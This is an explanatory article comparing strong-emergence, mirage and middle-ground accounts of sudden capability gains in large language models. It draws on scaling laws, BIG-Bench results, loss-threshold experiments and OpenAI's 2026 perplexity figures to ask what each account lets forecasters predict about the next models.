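# Strong emergence, mirage and middle-ground views of AI capability gains, and what each implies for forecasting the next models

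## What the three views disagree about

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Developers build each new model with more computing power, more data or better methods than the last, and most abilities improve a little each time. But some abilities seem to appear suddenly, with one generation of models failing at a task almost completely and the next able to do it. Since 2022, researchers have argued over whether these jumps are real and whether they could have been predicted. The answer matters to anyone who has to forecast what a model will be able to do before it is built.

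A recent example comes from OpenAI, which had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's account that, after an upgrade to a stronger model, answers to long-standing questions arrived one after another in a single Slack thread. Whether this was a sudden gain in ability, as it appears from outside, depends on how close the earlier models had come and whether anyone had a measurement that would have shown it.

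### Loss, and the scores people care about

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability it gives to each next token in a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers then fine-tune the model on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, Pachocki describes pretraining as the stage that creates a model's latent capabilities, and the later techniques as ways of drawing them out.

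The standard measure of pretraining is the training loss, also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens, so lower is better. Despite the name, developers usually measure it on text that they kept out of training. OpenAI uses a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model under the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to settle open problems. If those are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right next token went from 37% to 40% to 47%, a strikingly small change compared with the gains in capability that came with it.

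Loss falls with computing power in a regular way, which researchers write as a power law:

L(C) = L₀ + aC^(−b)

L is the loss and C is the compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) spent on training. L₀ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable. The constant a sets the size of the loss above the floor, and b sets how fast that loss shrinks as compute grows. If b is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the loss above the floor. Wei, Tay and colleagues note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

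The power law describes loss, but people care about downstream scores, such as results on exams, programming tasks, translation and proofs. The disputed jumps are in these scores, and most of the difficulty is in predicting them from loss. Many of the tasks are scored by exact match, which counts an answer only if every part of it is right. A model that computes 123 + 456 as 578 gets the same zero as one that replies with gibberish. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests, Wei and colleagues found that loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose downstream scores were near chance. That improvement still did not enable them to predict the scale at which those scores would rise sharply.

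### Sharpness and foreseeability

The same paper gave the definition the field has used since. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Performance stays near random guessing until models reach some critical scale, then rises well above chance.

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, noticed that the short form of this definition (absent in small models, present in large ones) includes neither suddenness nor surprise, although the argument needs both. Read literally, it would count a professional basketball player's jump shot as emergent because he didn't have it at age five, even though he developed it through years of small gains. Wei and colleagues clearly meant something narrower, which contains two separate claims. The first is about sharpness,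 or how little added scale or time separates near-zero from high performance. The second is about foreseeability, or whether someone could have said beforehand where the jump would occur. People often conflate the two, but in real cases one can hold without the other.

Accuracy on three-digit addition jumped sharply as models grew, and the jump was foreseeable, at least in principle. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the usual accuracy figures of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford later scored the same task by how many tokens of each answer were wrong. That score improved smoothly, and they could derive the jump in exact-match accuracy from it. But CSET points out that they devised the finer score after others had seen the jump. This case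 therefore shows that a forecast was possible, though nobody made one. The series also had no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so we cannot tell how steeply accuracy rose between those sizes.

The Word in Context benchmark, which tests whether a model can tell the senses of a word apart, is the best early example of a jump that was both sharp and unforeseen. GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs, did no better than chance when given a single example. Its developers suggested that a model that only predicts the next token might be wrong for this task, and proposed training one of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM later showed that scale was enough, since it kept the next-token design. Its score jumped clearly above chance between the version with 62 billion parameters, which used roughly GPT-3's compute, and the one with 540 billion, which used nearly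 ten times as much.

Gradual, expected progress gets less attention than surprising gains. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple, 2025) fitted the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks directly to the training budget. With the ratio of training tokens to parameters held fixed, a simple power law described the results well. For tasks like these, a developer can predict the next model's score by extending the curve.

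The remaining case is change that is gradual but still surprises people. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models by release date. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Their fitted line becomes about seven times steeper, without a sudden drop. Anyone who had extended the earlier line would have badly underestimated the fall by the end of 2026. Foreseeability also depends on who is forecasting and what information they have, and people inside OpenAI may well have expected the change.

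### The choice of axis

The bend also depends on the horizontal axis. Some of it might vanish if the results were plotted against compute instead of dates, since OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, as Free Press Journal reports. Any jump similarly depends on the horizontal axis, for which there are at least four candidates.

No ability appears at a fixed scale, whether scale is measured in parameters or in training compute. Parameter count was the popular measure for years, but it can be badly misleading. The language models Gopher and Chinchilla both rose above chance on groups of topics from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, at about 5 × 10²³ FLOPs of training compute, although Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla had 70 billion. Compute can mislead too. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter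 PaLM beat chance while LaMDA and GPT-3 stayed close to it, despite having more parameters and more training compute. They suspect that PaLM did better because of better data and differences in architecture.

Training loss takes some of this into account, because better data or a better design improves prediction. That is part of its appeal to Pachocki, who wants it as a common yardstick for the industry. His milestones resemble thresholds: fluent conversation at 0.99, productive step-by-step reasoning at 0.91, and below 0.8 what he calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. He stresses that it was not at all clear in advance that these abilities would appear at those levels. He expects more between 0.68 and 0.7 and, according to Free Press Journal, says that OpenAI does not know what they will be. A smooth measure has therefore not yet let anyone forecast particular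 abilities. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also cites Microsoft's AI chief's objection that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times attributes this to differences in their mixtures of training data and in how they cut text into tokens.

A base model's loss may also not reflect large gains from post-training, as Hindustan Times notes. Suppose a developer builds several successive releases on the same pretrained model and improves each one only through post-training. An accurate graph of the gains against that model's loss would show a vertical line, because the loss stays the same, while an equally accurate graph against release date would show them spread over months or years.

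Release date is the crudest of the four axes because it mixes scale, method and commercial timing, but forecasters usually have to use it because outsiders rarely learn a new model's compute or loss before it appears. "The next generation" here therefore means a developer's next flagship release, which may differ from the last one in method as well as scale. The definition specifies flagships because developers also release many lighter or cheaper variants. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 major models released by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026 by 18 November, many of them such variants. Even flagships now come close together. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Claude Fable 5.2 to 9 November, Gemini 4 Carbon to 10 November and GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November. A new generation can come from a new pretraining run or from a couple of months of further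 work on the same base, and a jump in capability would be much less surprising after a new pretraining run.

### Three readings of a jump

On the strong-emergence view, the abilities that matter are typically like Word in Context, appearing sharply at thresholds that nobody can foresee from weaker models. The mirage view starts from the example of three-digit addition. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the 2023 argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that all-or-nothing scores jump while the quantities underneath them change smoothly and predictably.

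Middle-ground views hold that some jumps are artifacts of scoring and others are real. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, takes this position, citing sharp transitions that also appear in continuous measures and in models' internal representations. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes how real jumps can be consistent with a smooth loss curve. If a model learns many small skills, each abruptly but at different times, the average loss across them still falls smoothly.

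| View | What happens in the model | What the score adds | What can be forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong-emergence | Some abilities appear sharply at a threshold | Little; a finer score would still show the jump | The loss, and that new abilities will come, but not which ones or where |
| Mirage | The ability improves smoothly | The jump itself | The jump too, given a finer score and enough test data |
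| Middle-ground | Some abilities change abruptly, others smoothly | Some jumps, and extra steepness in others | Jumps made by scoring; real ones only where an earlier sign exists |

The three views lead to different interpretations of OpenAI's mathematics result. A proof with one broken step normally counts for nothing, so solving an open problem is scored almost entirely as pass or fail. Someone who holds the mirage view would therefore expect earlier models' failed attempts to have been getting steadily better, while someone who holds the strong-emergence view would expect no such trend. On a middle-ground view, either could be true, or the model could have improved smoothly until its proofs were good enough to be worth a mathematician's time, which is a real change in usefulness without an abrupt change inside the model. Grading the old attempts for partial progress would help decide between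 these explanations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a claim of emergence as stronger when it holds across different metrics, test items and prompts, and when someone can identify a mechanism behind it.

Philosophers use "strong emergence" for something far more radical than the AI view of that name. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level, and he thinks consciousness is the only clear example. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, finds the strong kind "uncomfortably like magic" and defends a weak kind, in which the behaviour of the whole follows from the parts but can be derived only by simulation. The strong-emergence view of AI is much closer to Bedau's weak kind, because it holds that finding out what a model can do requires training and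 testing it. Wei and colleagues credit their idea of emergence to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". Anderson's point, as Krakauer and colleagues explain it, was that large systems need new descriptions at their own level, which doesn't require an abrupt change. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, likewise treats novelty as the defining mark of emergence, and says that nobody has established discontinuity or unpredictability, the two properties at issue in the debate over language models, as either necessary or sufficient for it.

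## The strong-emergence view: abilities appear at unforeseen thresholds

Proponents of strong emergence have to show that models stay at chance on a task through a long stretch of growth, and that no measurement from that stretch would have let a forecaster predict where it would end. A flat curve alone proves neither, because the score may be too coarse or too few models may have been tested. Researchers first made the case with results from models that several companies had trained for other reasons. A controlled experiment followed in 2024, and OpenAI published its own figures in November 2026.

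### The curves of 2022

Wei and colleagues collected results for five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Most of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new question, and the model answers without further training. The researchers plotted scores against training compute and picked out the curves that met their definition of emergence.

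Dozens of abilities have appeared abruptly as models grew. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 and LaMDA got almost nothing right over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs for GPT-3 and 10²³ for LaMDA. Performance jumped in a similar way when models had to turn phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, unscramble words, or answer questions in Persian. TruthfulQA tests whether models answer truthfully, and its writers chose questions that GPT-3 tended to get wrong. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, and neither did small versions of Gopher, but the largest Gopher beat chance by more than 20%.

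The table gives a selection from the survey's list, with the smallest model that showed each ability.

| Ability | Model | Training compute (FLOPs) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers with written working (after fine-tuning) | LaMDA | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | 40 million |
| Classifying toxic comments | Gopher | 1.3 × 10²² | 7.1 billion |
| 3-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion |
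| Gaining from chain-of-thought on maths word problems | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10²³ | 68 billion |
| Judging whether its own answers are right | Anthropic model | 2.6 × 10²³ | 52 billion |
| 4- and 5-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ | 280 billion |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

These thresholds are approximate. Five abilities on the full list first appear in GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters, its largest size. The next size down had about a thirteenth of the compute, so the real thresholds could lie anywhere between the two. The evidence that performance is flat at smaller sizes is stronger than the evidence for where it starts to rise, because each flat stretch includes results from several models.

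The BIG-Bench paper proposes a measure of how sharply scores rise with model size. For each task, it divides the gain between the lowest and highest scores by the median step between neighbouring model sizes. A task with a high ratio is a "breakthrough" task. Suppose six models of increasing size score 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 44%. The gain is 44 points and the median step is 1, so the ratio is 44. If the same gain came in five equal steps of 8.8 points, the ratio would be 5. The ratio is useful for ranking a couple of hundred tasks without inspecting graphs, but it depends on the spacing of the models and on the score chosen for each task. Leaving out a middle-sized model can turn a steady climb into a breakthrough. The ratio also doesn't measure whether a jump was foreseeable, since a task could have a ratio of 44 even if somebody had correctly forecast its jump.

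Wei and colleagues conceded that scoring long answers by exact match may make a series of small improvements look like a sudden jump. But they pointed out that many of the jumps occur on classification tasks, where the model only picks an option. This is a fair argument that long answers don't explain every jump. However, picking an option is also scored as either right or wrong, so the probability the models gave the right option could still have been rising gradually before the jump.

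### Methods that work only in large models

Methods that helped only larger models also supported the view. In chain-of-thought prompting, the solved examples include their intermediate steps, so the model writes out its own steps before answering. On maths word problems, LaMDA did better with this method than with ordinary prompting only from about 10²³ FLOPs. Fine-tuning on written instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and began to help at roughly the same scale of compute as chain-of-thought prompting.

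Scoring can't easily explain a reversal like that. A coarse score can hide a small benefit, but it shouldn't make a benefit look like a harm as long as it never falls when the underlying ability rises. The larger models were different, at least in how they responded to this training.

The episode also shows how tests on small models can mislead. A developer who tried instruction fine-tuning on an 8-billion-parameter model in 2021 would have had good reason to drop it. Chain-of-thought turned out to matter even more. In OpenAI's post, Pachocki recounts that GPT-4 could use written reasoning productively, and that this motivated the company to train for it directly, which led to today's reasoning models. Someone experimenting only with small models would have seen little sign that this was possible.

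The thresholds for methods later changed, though. Wei and colleagues report that another team soon got instruction-following from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. OpenAI then used human feedback to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model that human raters preferred to much larger ones on a broad set of uses. The threshold of 10²³ FLOPs therefore applied only to one training method in one kind of model. Forecasters can't assume that a model of familiar size will lack an ability, because someone may find a better way to train it.

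### How a smooth loss can contain a sudden ability

Sudden gains in single skills can disappear in the average that makes up the loss. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, gave this explanation early on, and defenders of the view still use it. Written out, the average looks like this:

L = w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + w₃ℓ₃ + …

Each w is the share of the text that requires one skill, and each ℓ is the model's loss on that share. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a million, and the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0.5 between one model and the next. The model has gone from nearly hopeless to fairly good at the skill, but its average loss has dropped by only 0.0000045. OpenAI's measured loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, roughly 18,000 times as much, so the new skill would be impossible to detect from the average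 loss. Ganguli and colleagues compare the problem to forecasting weather, where a single day is much harder to predict than the seasonal average.

The argument shows only that abilities could appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. Evidence is needed to show that they do, and the paper's examples vary in strength. Every version of Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on the MMLU exam, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%, but that gap of almost fifty times in size is far too wide to show a sharp change. In a family of Google models that write computer programs, the share of programs that solved the problem rose from 6% to 13% when the model roughly doubled in size, a sharp rise compared with the very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size. However, the larger model still failed 87% of the time, and few people would say it had acquired the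 ability.

Ganguli and colleagues also point out that a language model accepts any text as input, so it may have abilities that nobody has thought to look for. These can surprise people regardless of the shape of any performance curve, because forecasters can't extrapolate results for a test that no one has run. The researchers tried language models as recommendation systems, a use nobody normally builds them for, and were surprised to find that they improved with scale, with hardly any explicit training data. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic.

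Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, makes a philosophical version of the case that focuses more on the dynamics of the networks. He argues that these abilities are genuinely emergent in the sense familiar from physics and biology. Each artificial neuron does simple, well-understood arithmetic, but nobody can work out from it what the whole network will do. He also stresses how sensitive training is to its starting point. In one experiment he cites, changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion had as much effect as replacing all the starting weights with new random ones.

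Training is chaotic, which is a good reason to expect that no one will derive a model's abilities from its equations. That is a much weaker claim than saying the abilities can't be forecast. The same chaotic process produces a loss that closely follows a power law, so sensitivity in the details doesn't prevent regularity in the totals. Similarly, weather forecasters can predict seasonal temperatures without deriving them from the motion of air molecules. We have to measure a particular ability to learn whether it is predictable like seasonal temperatures or erratic like the weather on a given day.

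### A threshold in the training loss

The models in the 2022 survey differed in data, design and size. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues at the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University removed most of those differences. They trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same architecture and tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, and each was trained on between 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. The team saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 sets of questions. This gave them an almost continuous record of performance during training, whereas earlier researchers had only a few finished models to compare.

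Models with the same loss got the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the 12 tests, including trivia, reading comprehension and common sense, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. The other four tests were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, a set of school maths problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of it. On these, all three models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to rise.

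The experiment also included 28 smaller training runs, with models of 300 million to 6 billion parameters trained on at most 500 billion tokens each. All of them scored close to chance on the same four tests. Someone who had only those 28 models could have drawn good curves for the other eight tests and predicted the larger models' scores. For the maths problems and the exams, they would have had a flat line and no way to tell when scores would start to rise. This is the most direct demonstration of the strong-emergence view under controlled conditions.

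#### The test with continuous scores

The year before, Schaeffer and colleagues had argued that all-or-nothing scoring creates such flat stretches. Du and colleagues therefore rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two measures that can show partial progress. One was the probability the model gives to the correct option, which stayed flat and then began to rise at the same loss as accuracy did.

The other is the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth:

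Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ŷᵢⱼ)²

Here N is the number of questions, ŷᵢⱼ is the probability the model gives to option j of question i, and yᵢⱼ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. The score improved before the loss reached 2.2, which at first sight looks like the kind of hidden progress Schaeffer and colleagues had in mind.

A model can halve its Brier score just by becoming less overconfident, without getting any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On four-option questions whose correct answers are evenly spread, a model that always answers A with complete confidence is right a quarter of the time and has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each option 25% every time scores 0.75, although its answers depend just as little on the questions. Only scores below 0.75 show that a model connects questions with answers, and the models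 got below 0.75 only after the loss had passed the threshold.

Du and colleagues respond similarly to an earlier result by Xia and colleagues, who found that the probability of the correct option rose smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. But the probability of the wrong options rose too, and the two diverged only near the end of training. The earlier rise therefore shows that the model had learned something about language, but not which answer was right.

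This is a strong answer, within limits, to the objection that the scoring method created the apparent threshold. The continuous scores cover only the two exams, and the maths results still rely on exact match. Scores rise above chance at 2.2 and then climb gradually, so the experiment is better evidence that the starting point was hidden than that the ability appeared all at once.

The agreement between the four tests is also weaker evidence than it seems, because one is a translation of another, two are broad exams, and all the models learned from the same text. Question format can't fully explain the flat stretch, because the reading test RACE has multiple-choice questions in much the same format and shows no such stretch. Du and colleagues suspect that MMLU and the maths problems are simply harder.

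#### What the threshold gives a forecaster

The paper turns its result into a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Performance above chance is zero until the loss L drops below a threshold η (the Greek letter eta), and after that it rises as L falls. When the amount of training text is fixed, the loss follows a power law in the number of parameters N:

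L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

This has the same form as the law for compute, with L∞ as the floor and N₀ and α as constants. Setting L(N) equal to η and solving for N gives the smallest model that will have the ability:

N = N₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

A developer can estimate L∞, N₀ and α from small training runs, but η has to come from a model that has already crossed that threshold. The formula therefore works well only for abilities that an earlier model has already acquired. Even then, it holds only for the same training text and tokenizer, since changing either shifts the loss. Du and colleagues also warn that larger models may have no further thresholds.

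### The figures from inside OpenAI

A sceptic could put many of the early surprises down to poor information. Outside researchers had a few models to look at and often didn't know their loss. It is harder to say that about Jakub Pachocki, whose company had both the loss of each generation and its own repeated tests on open mathematics problems. In OpenAI's post he still describes the new abilities as surprises. (His figures sit far below the 2.2 of the Zhipu experiment because they come from code and a different tokenizer, so the two sets of thresholds can't be compared.)

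Pachocki traces the pattern back to GPT-2, which he calls arguably the first model to write coherent paragraphs consistently, and GPT-3, which could learn a task from a few examples. His later milestones range from fluent conversation, at a log-perplexity of 0.99, to solving open problems, at 0.76. Log-perplexity fell by only 0.15 between GPT-4 and the model that began solving open problems.

OpenAI could follow this number closely and still get little warning from it, partly because of the averaging that Ganguli and colleagues described. The loss alone also doesn't predict any particular ability. To forecast from the loss whether a model would solve open problems, OpenAI would have needed the η for that ability, and no earlier model had solved enough open problems for OpenAI to estimate it.

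The tests also make forecasting harder. Pachocki notes that it would make little sense to run GPT-2 or GPT-3 on most modern benchmarks, and that models had largely maxed out the older ones by around GPT-4. No single test therefore gives a useful curve from 2019 to 2026, so a forecaster has to combine short curves from different tests. The loss is the only measure that stays informative over the whole period, but it is the least directly related to what people want a model to do. Pachocki adds that OpenAI may not yet be testing for the abilities he expects at 0.68 to 0.70.

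His one extrapolation is that, after the rush of results in mathematics, something similar could conceivably happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027. He bases this guess on an analogy with mathematics, since the loss curve suggests only that something may change, not what.

All this is testimony from a well-placed insider, which is valuable evidence about whether the abilities were foreseeable. Dated predictions that OpenAI's researchers had made and missed would be stronger evidence, but the post includes none. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, as saying that no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the graph. Even if he is right, that could be because such predictions are impossible or because hardly anyone tried to make them.

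### Objections to the loss thresholds

The most serious objection comes from OpenAI's own graph. As thezvi observes, pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released nearly three years apart. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also score similarly to each other. He attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. Pachocki himself says that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increases capabilities without lowering perplexity.

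A defender of the view can answer that post-training only brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining. On this account, GPT-4's loss was already low enough for productive reasoning, and OpenAI then spent a couple of years learning to exploit it. That may well be true, but if an ability can go unused for years after the loss has passed the relevant point, a forecaster who watches the loss will predict the ability years too early.

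The same problem affects the newest results. The 2026 models have a lower loss than the 2025 models, but they have also had better post-training. thezvi asks how much of the link between loss and mathematical ability is due to everything improving over time. To find out, OpenAI would have to give the same post-training to two base models, one on each side of the supposed threshold, and compare them.

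#### Is the shape of the graph real?

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worries that part of the graph may be a measurement artefact, according to thezvi, who doubts it but grants that it is possible and that the held-out sample is small.

One possible explanation is the switch to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, which the graph may not correct for. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens a text is split into. Suppose a file takes 1,000 tokens at a loss of 0.90 each, for a total of 900. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 950 longer tokens and the model predicts the file equally well, the loss per token rises to about 0.95. An uncorrected switch could therefore have made progress in the years after GPT-4 look slower than it was. Taylor and McCoy confirm in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* that different tokenizers create systematic differences in perplexity.

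The usual remedy is to divide by a quantity that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, the number of bytes in the file:

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

A single switch at GPT-4o can't explain the steep fall of 2026, which began long afterwards, but it could exaggerate the contrast between the two periods.

A small sample matters less when every model is tested on the same text, because much of the luck in choosing that text then affects them all alike. The greater risk is that this sample, one company's internal code, is unusual. A developer that trains a model on more code will lower its loss on the sample without necessarily improving the model elsewhere. Pachocki concedes a version of this in a footnote to OpenAI's post, where he says that the ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3 to predict code is a poor guide to their general capabilities because of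 what they were trained on. He chose the measure because it is the one OpenAI relies on most.

#### What a step in the loss is worth

PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. For example, if a model raises its probability for an easy token from 90% to 99%, its loss on that token falls from 0.105 to 0.010, even though it would have guessed correctly either way. Enough changes like that can lower the average loss substantially without any new ability.

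Nobody knows the floor of the loss either, so it is hard to judge how large a step from 0.76 to 0.69 would be. If the floor is 0.3, that step removes about 15% of the loss that training can still remove. If the floor is 0.6, it removes about 44%. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, which would make the past spacing between milestones a poor guide to future spacing.

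Finally, Pachocki named the thresholds after the abilities had appeared. If a number falls steadily, each impressive first will coincide with some value of it, and those values would look like thresholds even if every ability had improved gradually. The post also leaves out how well the model just before the one at 0.76 did on the same mathematics problems, so readers can't tell how sharp the change was. These problems don't undermine the claim that the abilities were unforeseen, but they make the figures much weaker evidence for thresholds than for surprise.

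#### A second company on the same scale

Microsoft has since supplied a comparison that avoids some of these problems. thezvi quotes its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, giving a log-perplexity of 0.819 for the company's model, MAI-2 Base. Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the same test data, and the model has the same tokenizer, so the numbers are directly comparable. Suleyman describes MAI-2 Base as broadly similar to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. He calls Microsoft's access to the data a special case and suggests using bits per byte for comparisons with other laboratories.

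One more number can't establish a threshold, but it allows a better test than any graph of OpenAI's models alone. If the loss largely determines what a model can be trained to do, MAI-2 Base should be roughly as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol after comparable post-training, even though another company built it. If it turns out much less or much more capable, the data and methods matter more than the loss, and the levels Pachocki lists would apply only to OpenAI's models.

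### What a forecaster can and cannot state

On the strong-emergence view, a forecaster can estimate the next model's loss from the planned compute if the developer uses a similar recipe. The acceleration that Cotra and colleagues found in 2026 is a warning that recipes change. If an earlier model from the same recipe has already shown where a threshold lies, the forecaster can also say which run will pass it.

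Beyond that, forecasts have to be about groups of abilities. Wei and colleagues described the tasks that models could not yet do as prime candidates for the next jump. In 2022, BIG-Bench alone had dozens of them, many involving abstract reasoning such as chess or difficult mathematics. A forecaster could calculate what share of the tasks at chance in one generation rose clearly above chance in the next, and expect a similar share next time. If three out of ten did so before, the forecaster would give each task now at chance about a 30% probability, without predicting which ones will improve. The figure depends heavily on who chose the tasks and how hard they are, but it can be checked against the next generation's results.

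On this view, forecasters cannot confidently rule out an ability in the next model, because a score of zero today doesn't show whether a model is just short of the threshold or far from it. They also cannot predict the date or loss at which an ability that no model has yet shown will appear, or list every ability to test for.

Pachocki's forecast for a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 fits this pattern closely. It predicts a kind of event but doesn't name an ability. That makes it very hard to refute, because a new model nearly always does something its predecessor could not. To make it a real test, someone would have to write down the candidate abilities, and the scores that would count as having them, before any model reaches that range.

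## The mirage view: the scoring makes the jump

If a test gives credit only for perfect answers, models can improve at every part of a task for several generations before any of them scores a point. The mirage view holds that most reported jumps arose this way, and that someone using a better score could have predicted them. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) gave the view its name and its main argument, which is that the choice of score can determine whether a graph shows a jump, even when the models and their answers stay the same.

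### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

The argument starts from the loss on the tokens of the correct answer. Schaeffer and colleagues assume, for illustration, that this loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

Here c and α are constants, and α is negative, so the loss shrinks as the model grows. Undoing the logarithm in the loss gives the chance p that the model gets one token right:

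p(N) = exp(−loss(N))

This chance rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that the answer has L tokens and the test requires all of them to be right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is p multiplied by itself L times:

exact match ≈ p^L

Schaeffer and colleagues compare this with the token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. On average it is about:

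token edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

Edit distance falls linearly as p rises. Exact match stays close to zero until p is high, and longer answers require a higher p.

| Chance p of each token being right | Exact match, L = 1 | Exact match, L = 10 | Exact match, L = 30 | Average wrong tokens out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% | about 1 in a billion | 15 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 11% | 0.12% | 6 |
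| 0.9 | 90% | 35% | 4% | 3 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 60% | 21% | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 90% | 74% | 0.3 |

Raising per-token accuracy p from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the average number of errors in a 30-token answer from 15 to 6, but exact match stays near zero. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts errors only from 3 to 0.3, but raises exact match from 4% to 74%.

The same thing happens on a graph of model size. If α is −0.5, a model with ten times the parameters has a bit less than a third of the loss. If the smallest model has p = 0.5, models 10, 100 and 1,000 times larger have p = 0.80, 0.93 and 0.98. These three larger models score 0.1%, 12.5% and 52% on exact match for 30-token answers. The smallest model and the one 10 times larger both score close to zero, although the larger one makes far fewer mistakes.

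Real errors aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate exact match. For a model that gets 90% of tokens right on 10-token answers, the formula predicts that 35% of answers will be entirely correct. If the model makes no mistakes on half the questions and gets 80% of tokens right on the other half, the actual figure will be about 55%. If it gets the first nine tokens of every answer right and always gets the tenth wrong, the figure will be zero. The formula explains why exact match tends to rise late and steeply, but predicting an actual percentage requires measuring how exact match relates to per-token accuracy.

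Multiple-choice tests distort progress differently. On a question with two options, a model can raise its probability for the right one from 10% to 49% without earning any credit, then get full credit for going from 49% to 51%. If the questions are about equally hard, models will pass 50% on many of them at nearly the same size. With more than two options, the result also depends on how the model divides its remaining probability among the wrong ones. Schaeffer and other co-authors examined this complication in 2024.

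### Whole answers are what people need

Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 survey, replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that exact match is often the score that matters. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but it is useless, and any rule for partial credit would be arbitrary. He adds that researchers try to improve whatever their benchmarks measure, so benchmarks should measure what people want.

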